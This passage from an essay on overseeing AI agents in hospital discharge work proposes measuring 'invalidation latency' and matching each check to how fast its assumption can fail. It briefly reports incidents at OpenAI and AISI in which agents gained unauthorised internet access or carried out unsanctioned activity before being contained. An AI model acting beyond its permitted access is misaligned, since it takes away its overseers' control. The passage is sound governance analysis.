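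Dykstra suggests measuring "invalidation latency", roughly how long it takes to withdraw a claim after its basis has failed. An annual review would have been far too slow for the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI's agents had unauthorised internet access by 26 May, and OpenAI didn't block all outside connections from that environment until eight weeks later, on 20 July, although it had closed some of the routes in early July. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity lasted about three days, and staff contained it within roughly an hour of discovering it.

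The second view is more convincing for assumptions that can fail quickly. The controls may be familiar, but a hospital can't rely on last year's evidence that they work if the model, its tools or its credentials have changed since. The hospital can decide how often to check each assumption based on how soon it might fail and how much harm the agent could do before anyone noticed. The age of the pharmacy records needs an automatic check before every proposal, while the decision to use an agent for discharges at all might need a review only once a year.

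Automatic checks can also delay care by blocking an agent. If the connection to the pharmacy fails one evening a week and holds up four discharges each time, about 200 patients a year will wait longer to go home. The hospital therefore needs enough staff on duty in the evening who still know how to prepare a discharge without the agent.
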